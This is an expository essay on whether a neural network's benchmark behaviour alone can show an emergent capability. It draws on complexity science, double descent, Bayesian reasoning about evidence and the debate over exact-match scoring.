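# Knowledge-in and knowledge-out emergence: whether behaviour alone can show that a neural network has gained an emergent capability

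## Emergence, neural networks and two kinds of evidence

A system of many parts shows emergence when it has properties that no single part has. For example, many water molecules together have pressure, and many ants together form a colony. The word comes from nineteenth-century debates about evolution and later spread through physics and biology. AI researchers have recently applied it to abilities that appear in neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disagree about what the word should mean in this context and what evidence would justify using it.

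*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites language models that got 1% of three-digit additions right with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. The largest network may be organised differently inside, around a procedure for adding. Or it may only have more of what the smaller ones had, either more memorised sums or a slightly better chance of getting each digit right, until whole answers started to come out correct. The 80% score fits both explanations, so the question is whether behaviour alone can distinguish them or whether one has to look inside the network.

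### Emergence in complexity science

Complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, has no agreed definition of emergence. Krakauer and his co-authors at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, require at least that a much shorter description of the system exists and still predicts what the system will do. Their example is a fluid. Molecular dynamics follows the position and momentum of every molecule, while fluid dynamics treats the fluid as a continuum and follows a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

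*Coarse-graining* means replacing many fine-grained variables with a few that still predict the system's behaviour. An *effective theory* is a set of rules that uses only those few variables and predicts the system at that level. The coarse description *screens off* the molecules if someone who knows the pressure and the flow could not improve the forecast by learning about individual molecules.

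Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, turn this into an exact condition. Let $a$ be the detailed state of the system, $E_{\text{micro}}$ the rule that carries the detailed state forward in time, and $\Phi$ the coarse-graining map, which sends many detailed states to one coarse state. A coarse theory with its own rule $E_{\text{macro}}$ emerges from the detailed one when

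$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a)).$$

Following every molecule for a minute and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging first and then running the fluid equations for a minute. In practice the match is approximate and holds only in some range of conditions. Such a match is hard to achieve because most ways of discarding information ruin prediction. For example, the position and momentum of the Earth's centre of mass are enough to forecast its orbit, but the position alone is not.

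The accuracy of the approximation can depend on the number of parts. In *What is emergence, after all?*, Rizi (2025) uses the example of temperature, which for a gas of $N$ particles is proportional to their average squared speed, with a relative uncertainty of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a hundred particles the uncertainty is 10%, so temperature is a poor summary. For $10^{23}$ particles it is about three parts in a trillion.

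The physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is the classic statement of the idea. Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He illustrated this with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a lopsided pyramid, but the laws that govern it are symmetric, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so the lopsidedness averages away. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should flip in theory, but nobody had measured it doing so. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with some 40 atoms, keeps its handedness permanently, even though the same symmetric laws govern it. Anderson called this *broken symmetry*. A chemist needs the concept of handedness to describe the sugar, but the concept is useless for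 ammonia. Anderson's most striking case was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed 30 years before they managed to explain it. *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991) later described the new symmetry of such a system as an "emergent property".

*On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) classes Anderson's view as *weak* emergence because he fully accepted reductionism. Weak emergence means that the higher-level behaviour follows from the lower level in principle, however hard the derivation. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues went further in *More Really is Different* (2008). They proved that for an infinite version of the Ising lattice, a standard idealised magnet, many large-scale properties cannot in general be derived from the microscopic description. The weak sense is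 the relevant one for neural networks, because a network is finite and anyone who has a copy can compute exactly what it will output. It is still an open question whether some shorter description would predict the output too.

Emergence as described so far doesn't require surprise. Carroll and Parola point out that surprise depends on the observer, and that someone can always claim to have expected the result. They propose replacing it with an objective measure, the length of the formula needed for the coarse-graining map. Density and pressure have short formulas. A glider in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, has no definition much shorter than a list of which cells are on.

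Emergence also does not require suddenness, as Krakauer and colleagues stress. The uncertainty in a gas's temperature shrinks steadily as particles arrive, and no single particle's arrival gives the gas a temperature. Suddenness can also occur without emergence. A combination lock stays shut with three of its four digits right and opens with the fourth, but explaining this requires no new theory of the lock. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) accordingly conclude that an abrupt performance curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

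### Phase transitions

People who associate emergence with sudden change usually have a phase transition in mind, which is a qualitative change in a system's organisation as some quantity passes a critical value. In a fridge magnet, billions of electron spins, each a tiny magnet, point the same way, so their effects add up. Above a critical temperature, which Rizi puts at around 450°C, the spins are no longer aligned and the magnetism disappears.

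The *control parameter* is the quantity that the experimenter varies, here temperature. The *order parameter* is a coarse-grained quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other, here the overall magnetisation. Both terms also apply outside physics. Suppose each pair in a large set of points is connected with probability $p$. The largest connected cluster holds a negligible share of the points when $p$ is low, but a non-negligible share once $p$ passes a critical value. In this example, $p$ is the control parameter and the largest cluster's share of the points is the order parameter.

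The magnet's magnetisation falls continuously to zero as it warms to the critical temperature, whereas water's density drops abruptly when it boils. Both are phase transitions because the organisation of the material changes. A jump in a measured quantity is therefore at best a hint of a phase transition, which matters for the comparison with neural networks.

The other detail is *universality*. Near their critical points, physically unrelated systems can follow identical large-scale laws. The liquid–gas transition, for example, belongs to the same class as the magnetic one. Rizi concludes that one cannot tell from the emergent behaviour alone which microscopic system produced it. Universality helps physicists because one theory covers many materials, but it is a reason for caution when inferring a network's internal workings from its performance.

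### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called its *weights* or parameters. The network computes its output from an input through a series of layers, and the intermediate values are called its *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

Training starts from random weights. Developers choose a *loss*, a number that is high when the output is far from the desired one, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model's basic task is *next-token prediction*, in which the model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half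 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. At intervals, developers save a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, which lets researchers later examine the network as it was at that point.

Programmers specify how a neural network learns and find out afterwards what it can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a trained model that has learned that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" takes an object, although no programmer specified either.

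Most current language models are *transformers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the design as a shared channel. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. At any depth, the list is therefore the initial one plus everything the components have added so far, which makes it feasible to isolate one component's contribution.

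The two main kinds of component are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it gives the positions it can draw on weights that add up to one, then brings in a weighted mix of the information they hold. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another might spread it widely. A multilayer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately.

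### Behavioural and internal evidence

*Behavioural evidence* comes from a network's inputs and outputs alone, as in exam-style benchmarks or a conversation with a chatbot. *Internal evidence* comes from examining the network's weights and activations, or from altering them and observing the effects. It is about the *mechanism*, meaning the internal parts and interactions that produce a given behaviour.

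Two networks could both add any two whole numbers below 100 without error, one using what is in effect a stored table of all 10,000 sums and the other adding digit by digit and carrying. Their answers to those 10,000 questions would be identical. Three-digit questions would reveal which network relies on the table, so a well-chosen behavioural test can give some information about how a network works inside. But a network with a bigger table would pass that test too, and any test set is finite. Barez and colleagues note that real models can likewise reach the same scores through a robust rule or a brittle shortcut. The test questions may also appear in the vast amount of web text that models train on.

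Behavioural tests still have large practical advantages. They are quick and cheap, and they don't require access to the weights, which users of a commercial model often lack. Internal analysis is slow and usually incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a mechanism can form gradually while the behaviour it supports appears all at once, so researchers like to track both across checkpoints.

Three tools for internal work recur in what follows.

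A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe works on new examples, the information is present in the activations. However, the network may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property.

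*Ablation* means disabling part of a network, commonly by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measuring the effect on performance. If a model can no longer add after an attention head is disabled, its ability to add depended on that head.

In *activation patching*, the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting one component's activations from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Rome", that component carries information that determines the city. The size of the effect is how much the patch lowers a score, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome".

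A probe by itself gives only correlational evidence, whereas ablation and patching are interventions and give causal evidence about the part they alter. Researchers can combine the approaches by using a probe to find a pattern of activation, then altering that pattern to see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Three uses of "emergent"

Writers on language models use "emergent" in at least three ways, which Krakauer and colleagues separate.

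"Emergence" most often refers to abrupt improvement with scale. In this sense, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, which is roughly the definition Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022. All the evidence for this kind of emergence is behavioural, consisting of test scores plotted against model size.

Another use of "emergence" covers abilities that nobody trained the model for specifically, such as drawing analogies or reasoning about tax law when the training task was to predict text. CSET extends this to every ability of a neural network, on the grounds that developers design only the architecture and the training algorithm. That is a fair description of how networks come about, but it helps little with the addition example, because both a memorised table and a general procedure would count as emergent. A narrower version, limited to abilities absent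 from the training material, would be more informative, but it is hard to apply when the training text is too large for anyone to know what is in it.

The remaining use of "emergence" is for new structure inside the network, such as an internal model of whatever the text describes. This use is closest to Anderson's sense and to the example of the fluid. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases where success at a task goes together with new coarse-grained representations in the network, and where a description in those terms predicts the behaviour so well that individual weights and activations add nothing to the prediction. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard in their survey, and add that most of the 137 abilities Wei's group catalogued as emergent have not been tested against it.

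An ability can count as emergent in one sense of the term but not in another. A bigger table of sums could produce a steep curve without any new structure, and a small network could acquire new structure without any change of scale. Krakauer and colleagues apply the strictest sense to language models because these systems draw their structure from a complex environment (*knowledge-in* emergence) rather than generating it from simple parts alone, as a magnet does (*knowledge-out* emergence).

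## The argument that behaviour is not enough

Krakauer and colleagues use the examples of a quartz crystal and a pocket calculator. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure. Nobody designed, trained or selected its atoms to do this, and the effect results collectively from how large numbers of them bond. A calculator also has properties that none of its parts has, and its user can predict the display from the rules of arithmetic without knowing the voltages in its circuits. But people rarely call its abilities emergent, because engineers built it to do arithmetic. Language models are hard to place between these examples because developers train a model towards a target but nobody specifies how it should get there.

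The distinction between knowledge-out and knowledge-in emergence is meant to deal with this. In the knowledge-out case, many identical or nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex, as the atoms in quartz do. In the knowledge-in case, a system that adapts or learns extracts facts and rules from a complex environment, and its complex behaviour reflects what it extracted. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems. Krakauer and colleagues allow that such a system can be emergent, but they think this is harder to establish than in the knowledge-out case, and that observing the system's behaviour is not enough to establish it.

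### The argument step by step

Their paper, which appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026, spreads the argument over several sections. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Training adjusts every component of a neural network individually. Order in a network therefore doesn't come for free from many copies of the same part, as order in a crystal does.
2. "Scale", the quantity on the horizontal axis of the benchmark plots, is not a single number like temperature. It stands for a large body of interdependent text, for a large set of interdependent weights, or for both at once.
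3. If extensive training has in effect programmed a capability into a network, the capability is not emergent.
4. A jump in accuracy need not reflect any reorganisation inside the network.
5. So outward behaviour is not sufficient to establish that a network has entered a new phase with a new emergent capability. Someone has to find out what the behaviour corresponds to inside.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that accuracy can jump without internal reorganisation. If that is true, a jump is insufficient evidence of an emergent capability, whatever one thinks about scale. The other steps explain why an inference from physics doesn't carry over to neural networks. A physicist who sees magnetisation appear in a cooling piece of iron has measured the alignment of the spins, because the magnetisation is their sum. Accuracy on an addition benchmark is not a sum over anything in the network,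 so a jump in accuracy does not measure a change in the network's internal organisation in the same way.

Krakauer and colleagues' own example, which resembles the combination lock, is a program that fails until its author adds one last control loop. They also describe a limiting case in which training goes so far that a network's internal variables match every external detail one for one. Such a network would perform superbly without containing or needing a coarse-grained model. They add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains, since training on text could then supply the details directly.

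How close a real network can come to this limit depends on the task. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model with 175 billion parameters has ample room for a table of their sums. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, hundreds of millions of times the number of parameters. A model that got nearly all of these sums right must be compressing the task, though the count isn't enough to show how.

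Internal changes can also happen without a jump. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained a small network to predict the next step of chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations. The network had 500 fixed random units feeding ten trainable ones. Its prediction error fell steadily throughout training, but two measures of its internal state followed timetables of their own:

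- The first compared networks whose fixed parts had different settings, and tracked how far the learned representation had become independent of those settings. It completed half of its change by about the 8th pass through the data.
- The other tracked how well the representation predicted its own next state, compared with what the individual units could predict. It fell at first, then recovered, and was halfway through its recovery only at about the 40th pass.

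The late recovery vanished when Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the training targets, so it depended on learning the real task. A positive value of the self-prediction measure would have been enough to show emergence, but the measure stayed negative throughout, as it typically does in large networks. The experiment therefore neither proves emergence nor rules it out. It shows that a network can go through distinct internal phases while its performance curve stays smooth.

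### Is scale really unlike temperature?

The claim about scale seems to conflate the control parameter with the state of the system, which physicists keep separate. Cooling a magnet changes billions of spins, but the experimenter changes only the temperature. Similarly, a network's weights are its state, while the number of weights is a single control parameter. The amount of training text is also a single parameter, provided that the extra text comes from the same mixture as before.

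Several recent theoretical studies identify control parameters of this kind in simple networks. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two-layer networks, where the control parameter is the ratio of training examples to input dimensions. Above a critical ratio, the network learns the relevant features of the data, and its test error drops abruptly late in training. The drop comes from a measurable change in the curvature of the loss. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), the control parameter is the size of the dataset. A measure of how far the network has learned a feature stays at zero up to a critical size and then rises abruptly.

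Other studies vary the training settings. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that one number, the overall size of the weights, controls how long a network takes to go from memorising to generalising. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) maps the phases of training against the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights.

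So a trained network can have a low-dimensional control parameter, and an abrupt improvement can reflect real internal reorganisation. However, these networks are much simpler than a language model, and the theory relies on idealised data. When a developer releases a larger language model, the text mixture, architecture and length of training may all have changed along with the parameter count. A plot of accuracy against "scale" then compares systems that differ in several ways. The complaint is fair, but it concerns how people run the comparison, and a more careful experiment could address it.

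### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and hold that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them are met:

- *Scaling*: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation, which has a new and simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation again permits a new description.
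- *Compression*: the system contains compressed representations and uses them to represent things more faithfully or efficiently.
- *Novel bases*: the system discovers new elements, a sort of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
- *Generalisation*: in a system that adapts, capabilities that arose from one task help to solve different ones.

An outside observer can test for generalisation without examining the network's internals, but generalisation alone does not establish emergence under Krakauer and colleagues' account. Their paper's conclusion reserves the word for cases that meet "one or more" of the conditions, which could imply that generalisation is enough. Elsewhere, however, they require at a minimum that coarse-grained variables explain the behaviour and screen off the weights and activations. Generalisation is a sign that such variables may exist, but it is hard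 to establish while the training data are unknown, because nobody can be sure that a task is new to the model.

### Double descent and the spectra of weights

Krakauer and colleagues apply their standard to two findings about how a model's error on new data changes with its size. In classical statistics, a model with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many fits the noise, so the error falls and then rises as the model grows. In neural networks, the error often falls again once the model is large enough to fit every training example exactly. This pattern is called *double descent*, and the size at which the model can first fit the examples exactly is the *interpolation threshold*.

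Some researchers have proposed double descent as an example of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues reply that ordinary linear and polynomial regression also show it under the right conditions, and conclude that double descent provides no evidence of emergence.

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, give a reason to doubt that inference. They study linear regression itself. A "teacher" formula with $d$ weights generates $N$ noisy examples, and a "student" formula of the same form learns from them. The number of weights per example is $\alpha = d/N$, the variance of the noise is $D$, and $C$ is the average squared distance between the student's initial weights and the teacher's. For very large $d$ and $N$, and with no penalty on large weights, the student's error on new data ends up at

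$$\varepsilon = \frac{D}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha < 1), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,C + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,D \quad (\alpha > 1).$$

Take $D = C = 1$. The error is 2 with half as many weights as examples and 10 with nine-tenths as many. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and it is back down to 2.5 with twice as many weights as examples. (This simple set-up lacks the initial descent but has the peak and the fall after it.)

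Above the threshold, there are too few examples to fix all the student's weights, so a fraction $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ of any early disturbance persists forever. At $\alpha = 2$, half of it persists. None persists below the threshold, where the student's final weights don't depend on its initial weights. The fraction grows continuously from zero at the threshold, as magnetisation does when a magnet cools past its critical temperature. Li and Goldenfeld show that the mathematics matches a standard model of superconductivity. Double descent in linear regression is thus a phase transition, with a single control parameter when there is no penalty.

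The fact that regression is simple and familiar therefore doesn't count against emergence, since a gas is simple too. But Krakauer and colleagues are still right that double descent is no evidence of an emergent *capability*. The student has no internal layer in which to form a new representation, and although the learning process changes phase, the student computes the same kind of formula on both sides of the threshold.

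Krakauer and colleagues find a second result more persuasive, and attribute it to work in preparation by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard. It concerns convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and the *spectrum* of their weights, meaning how much the weights vary along each of many independent directions. As Krakauer and colleagues describe it, the spectrum changes from exponential to scale-free at the peak of double descent. In an exponential spectrum, each direction is weaker than the one before by a constant factor, so only a limited number matter. A scale-free spectrum has no such cut-off. Krakauer and colleagues interpret the change as a new set of building blocks becoming available for the task, and because performance improves along with it, they accept the result as an emergent capability.

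Guth and Ménard do not appear to have published this work by early December 2026, so readers can't check how many networks and tasks it covers. The closest published papers offer some support. Their earlier paper, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024), compares the main directions in the weights of image networks. Networks trained on correctly labelled images learned similar directions across different datasets, while networks trained on randomly labelled images learned quite different directions, which also resembled each other. A network can only memorise randomly labelled examples, so memorising and finding a pattern seem to produce recognisably different weights. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) mathematically derives a link between scale-free spectra and performance on new data, though only for shallow networks.

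Even if the unpublished result holds up, it would not meet the standard that Krakauer and colleagues set. A change in the spectrum shows that the weights have reorganised, but it doesn't supply a short description that predicts the network's answers. The fact that the change coincides with the peak also doesn't show that the reorganisation caused the improvement. To test that, someone would have to alter the spectrum and see whether performance changed.

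### Does the distinction concern origin or organisation?

Krakauer and colleagues include a table of five phenomena that they count as knowledge-in emergence, including flocking and Turing patterns. In a flock, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. Turing patterns are stripes or spots that form when one substance activates a reaction, another inhibits it, and the two diffuse at different speeds. Both count as knowledge-in because the local rules are products of evolution.

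However, both look like knowledge-out emergence in how they are organised. Every bird in a flock follows the same three rules. The table's source for flocking is Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer simulation, in which the birds flocked even though their rules came from a programmer. Similarly, a Turing pattern depends on the rates at which its substances react and diffuse, whether or not an organism made them.

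Krakauer and colleagues treat their contrast as equivalent to the biologist Stuart Newman's contrast between "generic" and "genetic", which runs into the same difficulty. Newman (2019), in *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution*, counts diffusion and chemical oscillation among the generic physical mechanisms, and describes how the molecules of animal cells recruited them. A Turing pattern in an embryo therefore combines generic physics with genetic ingredients. *Dynamical Patterning Modules, Biogeneric Materials, and the Evolution of Multicellular Plants* states that physics and genetics always act together in the development of form. On this view, the two words describe contributions to a single process, so we can't use them to classify whole systems.

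The same goes for neural networks. The linear student in Li and Goldenfeld's analysis is a trained system, but its phase transition doesn't depend on any particular knowledge in the data, which are random numbers. By contrast, a language model's grasp of French grammar depends heavily on the text it was trained on. One network could show both kinds of emergence.

The distinction therefore conflates where a system's rules came from with whether its parts are alike. A flock's rules evolved and its parts are uniform, whereas a trained network's rules were learned and its weights all differ. Uniformity matters more for the question of evidence. The three rules of flocking are already a short account of the flock, but a list of 175 billion different weights is not a short account of a network. There is no guarantee that a shorter one exists, so its existence has to be demonstrated. This is a good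 argument for looking inside the network, and it would hold equally if the weights had arisen by chance.

Their table also bears on whether training for a capability rules out emergence. One entry is the receptive field, the pattern of light to which a cell in the visual system responds. The table gives its local mechanism as a learning rule under which cells maximise the information they share. Krakauer and colleagues therefore accept, in general terms, that a product of learning can be emergent. Their remark that one would hardly call a "programmed" capability emergent must mean something narrower than that learning rules out emergence.

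The claim about programming makes sense if "programmed" refers to the means as well as the end. A loss function penalises wrong sums, but it contains no instruction to carry the one. Training might produce a network that stores each answer separately, which has no shorter description than the list of answers. Or it might produce a carrying procedure, which has a shorter description and which no developer specified. The target is the same in both cases, and possibly the training data too. The history of a capability therefore doesn't settle whether it is emergent, and assessing the claim about programming requires knowing what is in the network.

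Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of deep networks are emergent whether a jump in performance comes from scale, a threshold in the loss, examples in the prompt or anything else. He reasons that a network consists of simple units that interact nonlinearly, that no unit has the abilities of the whole, and that nobody can derive those abilities from the behaviour of the units without training the network and seeing what happens. He considers this the same kind of emergence as in physics, chemistry and biology. To show how intricate the dynamics are, he cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have as much effect as redrawing all the initial weights.

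This is a coherent use of the word, and Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that a steep curve can't define emergence. But his criterion is too easy to meet for the present purpose. In a network that stores 10,000 sums, no single unit can add, so a stored table would count as emergent along with a carrying procedure. Havlík also stresses that the higher level can't be derived from the lower, which is nearly the opposite of what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, a higher-level description that works. The sensitivity to initial weights doesn't decide between them. Networks that start from different weights often end up with similar representations, as Rajpal and Goodman note in reviewing earlier work. If so, many of the details that depend on the initial weights make little difference at the higher level, as one would expect if a coarser description screened them off.

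### Not what emergence is, or not evidence of it?

"Behaviour is not enough" can mean that emergence doesn't *consist* in behaviour. This is true on the definition Krakauer and colleagues use, since two networks could give identical answers but be organised differently. The phrase can also mean that behaviour is not *evidence* of emergence. This second claim doesn't follow from the first, because behaviour can be evidence of emergence without constituting it, as a fever can be evidence of an infection.

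They conclude that behaviour is "not sufficient to establish" a new phase, which is a weaker claim than saying that behaviour is no evidence. How much weaker depends on the test, as a small calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose a network either has a general procedure for addition or has a table of memorised sums, and that the odds beforehand are 1 to 4, so the procedure has a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule states that

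$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{procedure})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{table})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. An ordinary test uses sums like those in the training data, and either network would pass it with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability therefore stays at 20%, however high the score.

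A harder test, still purely behavioural, uses numbers longer than any in the training data. A network with the procedure passes with probability 0.8, and a network with the table passes with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 16, so a pass raises the odds that the network has the procedure from 1:4 to 4:1, and the probability from 20% to 80%. A failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

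The calculation depends on the 0.05. If the longer sums had been in the training data, the table might also pass with probability 0.8, and the ratio would be back to 1. Secrecy about training data therefore matters a great deal, because it prevents outsiders from checking whether the sums were included.

The conclusion also depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose there is a third possibility, a *bag of heuristics*, which is a large collection of narrow learned rules that together give correct answers. Suppose also that it extends to longer numbers as often as the procedure does. If the starting probabilities are 20% for the procedure, 60% for the memorised table and 20% for the heuristics, a pass lowers the table to about 9%. The other two rise to about 46% each, because the test does not distinguish between them.

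Behaviour can be strong evidence against particular alternatives to emergence, and better tests give stronger evidence. But it can't distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same answers on every test anyone has run. In that sense, Krakauer and colleagues are right that behaviour is not sufficient. The same limit applies to internal evidence. If a probe would succeed equally well whether or not the capability is emergent, its success also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

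### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also set a test for *emergent intelligence*, which a system could fail even if all its capabilities were emergent. They define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grained concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by applying a concept from one field to another with little modification. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics, acoustics and electromagnetism.

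They contrast this with the calculator, which contains many efficient methods but can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new use. They write that a mathematician is not just a huge collection of calculators. They describe intelligence as doing "more with less" and a growing collection of separate skills as doing "more with more". They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned to infer a hidden context by trial and error. Spoken instructions let the humans form the corresponding pattern of brain activity within minutes. As of September 2025, they regarded emergent intelligence as unproven in language models.

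In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human expertise would fail this test. In one study he cites, people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups along many roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. As in the story, the solution is to attack from many directions, here with weak rays. When they read the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution.

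Experts do no better than other people outside their specialities. Radiologists, for example, were no better at finding Waldo in a picture. Chess masters largely lose their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge arbitrarily, the stronger players had more trouble adapting than the weaker ones. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a vast store of specialised patterns, and that a machine made up of millions of narrow experts should count as generally intelligent if people do.

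The reply refutes any suggestion that intelligent people usually work from a few deep principles. It is a weaker objection to the ideal itself, since Kilov accepts the inverse square law and similar unifications as genuine cases. The radiation study also supports the reply less clearly than the figure of 3 in 15 suggests. In another of its experiments, everyone solved the problem once the researchers told them to use the story as a hint. They had failed to notice the analogy but could apply it after a short instruction, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues say about human understanding. Kilov's counterexample is a study of mathematical problems in which only 50–68% of students succeeded, even after being told which numbers in the two problems corresponded.

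Kilov's objection concerns intelligence, so it does not refute the argument about emergent capabilities, but his method bears directly on that argument. He uses only chess masters' performance on ordinary and scrambled boards to infer that they rely on stored patterns. A store of patterns and a general gift for remembering positions predict much the same performance on ordinary boards, but different performance on scrambled ones. Scrambled boards can therefore help distinguish between the two explanations, as the longer sums do for addition.

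## Sudden jumps on benchmarks as models grow

The dispute over sudden jumps in benchmark scores has been almost entirely about behaviour. Researchers have changed the models, the tests and the scoring, but have seldom looked inside the networks.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". When scores are plotted against model size, they stay near chance up to some size and then rise well above chance. They called this pattern a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. The definition does not mention an order parameter or any change inside the network.

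Three-digit addition became the standard example. Accuracy rose from about 1% to 8% and then 80% across increasingly large versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives the starting point as under 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, rather than 1% at 6 billion. These results are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself long superseded, solved 96.4% of a set of grade-school word problems, according to Berti and colleagues.

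The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family, so a threshold on one of these plots isn't a fixed property of the ability. Wei's group lists 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, while Google's later PaLM beat chance with only 62 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons.

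### How exact-match scoring makes a curve steep

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

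For a four-token answer, this gives:

| Probability of each token being right, $p$ | Whole answer right, $p^4$ | Average number of wrong tokens, $4(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2 |

Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 adds about 5 percentage points to accuracy, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The number of wrong tokens falls by 0.8 in both cases.

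To bring in model size, Schaeffer's group assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, say $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ negative. Because $p$ is $e$ to the power of minus the loss, the accuracy is about

$$\exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right).$$

When the answer is long, exact-match accuracy stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs, although the loss follows the same smooth scaling law throughout.

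The formula can also be used to estimate $p$ from accuracy. If the GPT-3 answers were four tokens long, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% imply values of $p$ of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. If the 1% figure is for a 6-billion-parameter model, $p$ rose by about 0.19 per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters and by about 0.11 per doubling after that. So accuracy could leap from 8% to 80% without the underlying improvement speeding up. This is only a rough illustration, because the sum of two three-digit numbers can have three or four digits and GPT-3's tokens need not be single digits.

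The independence assumption is also false, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge. If $p$ is 0.8, accuracy on four-token answers could be anything from 20% to 80%, depending on how the errors cluster. If the errors always came together, accuracy would equal $p$ and exact-match scoring wouldn't steepen the curve. Some clustering is likely, because carrying links the digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and rescored them by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions, because a small test can't reliably measure low accuracy. A model that gets 0.8% of sums right will score exactly zero on a 100-question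 test about 45% of the time. With more questions, every model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. It reports that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had marked as emergent there appeared under either exact match scoring or a multiple-choice rule that gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability.

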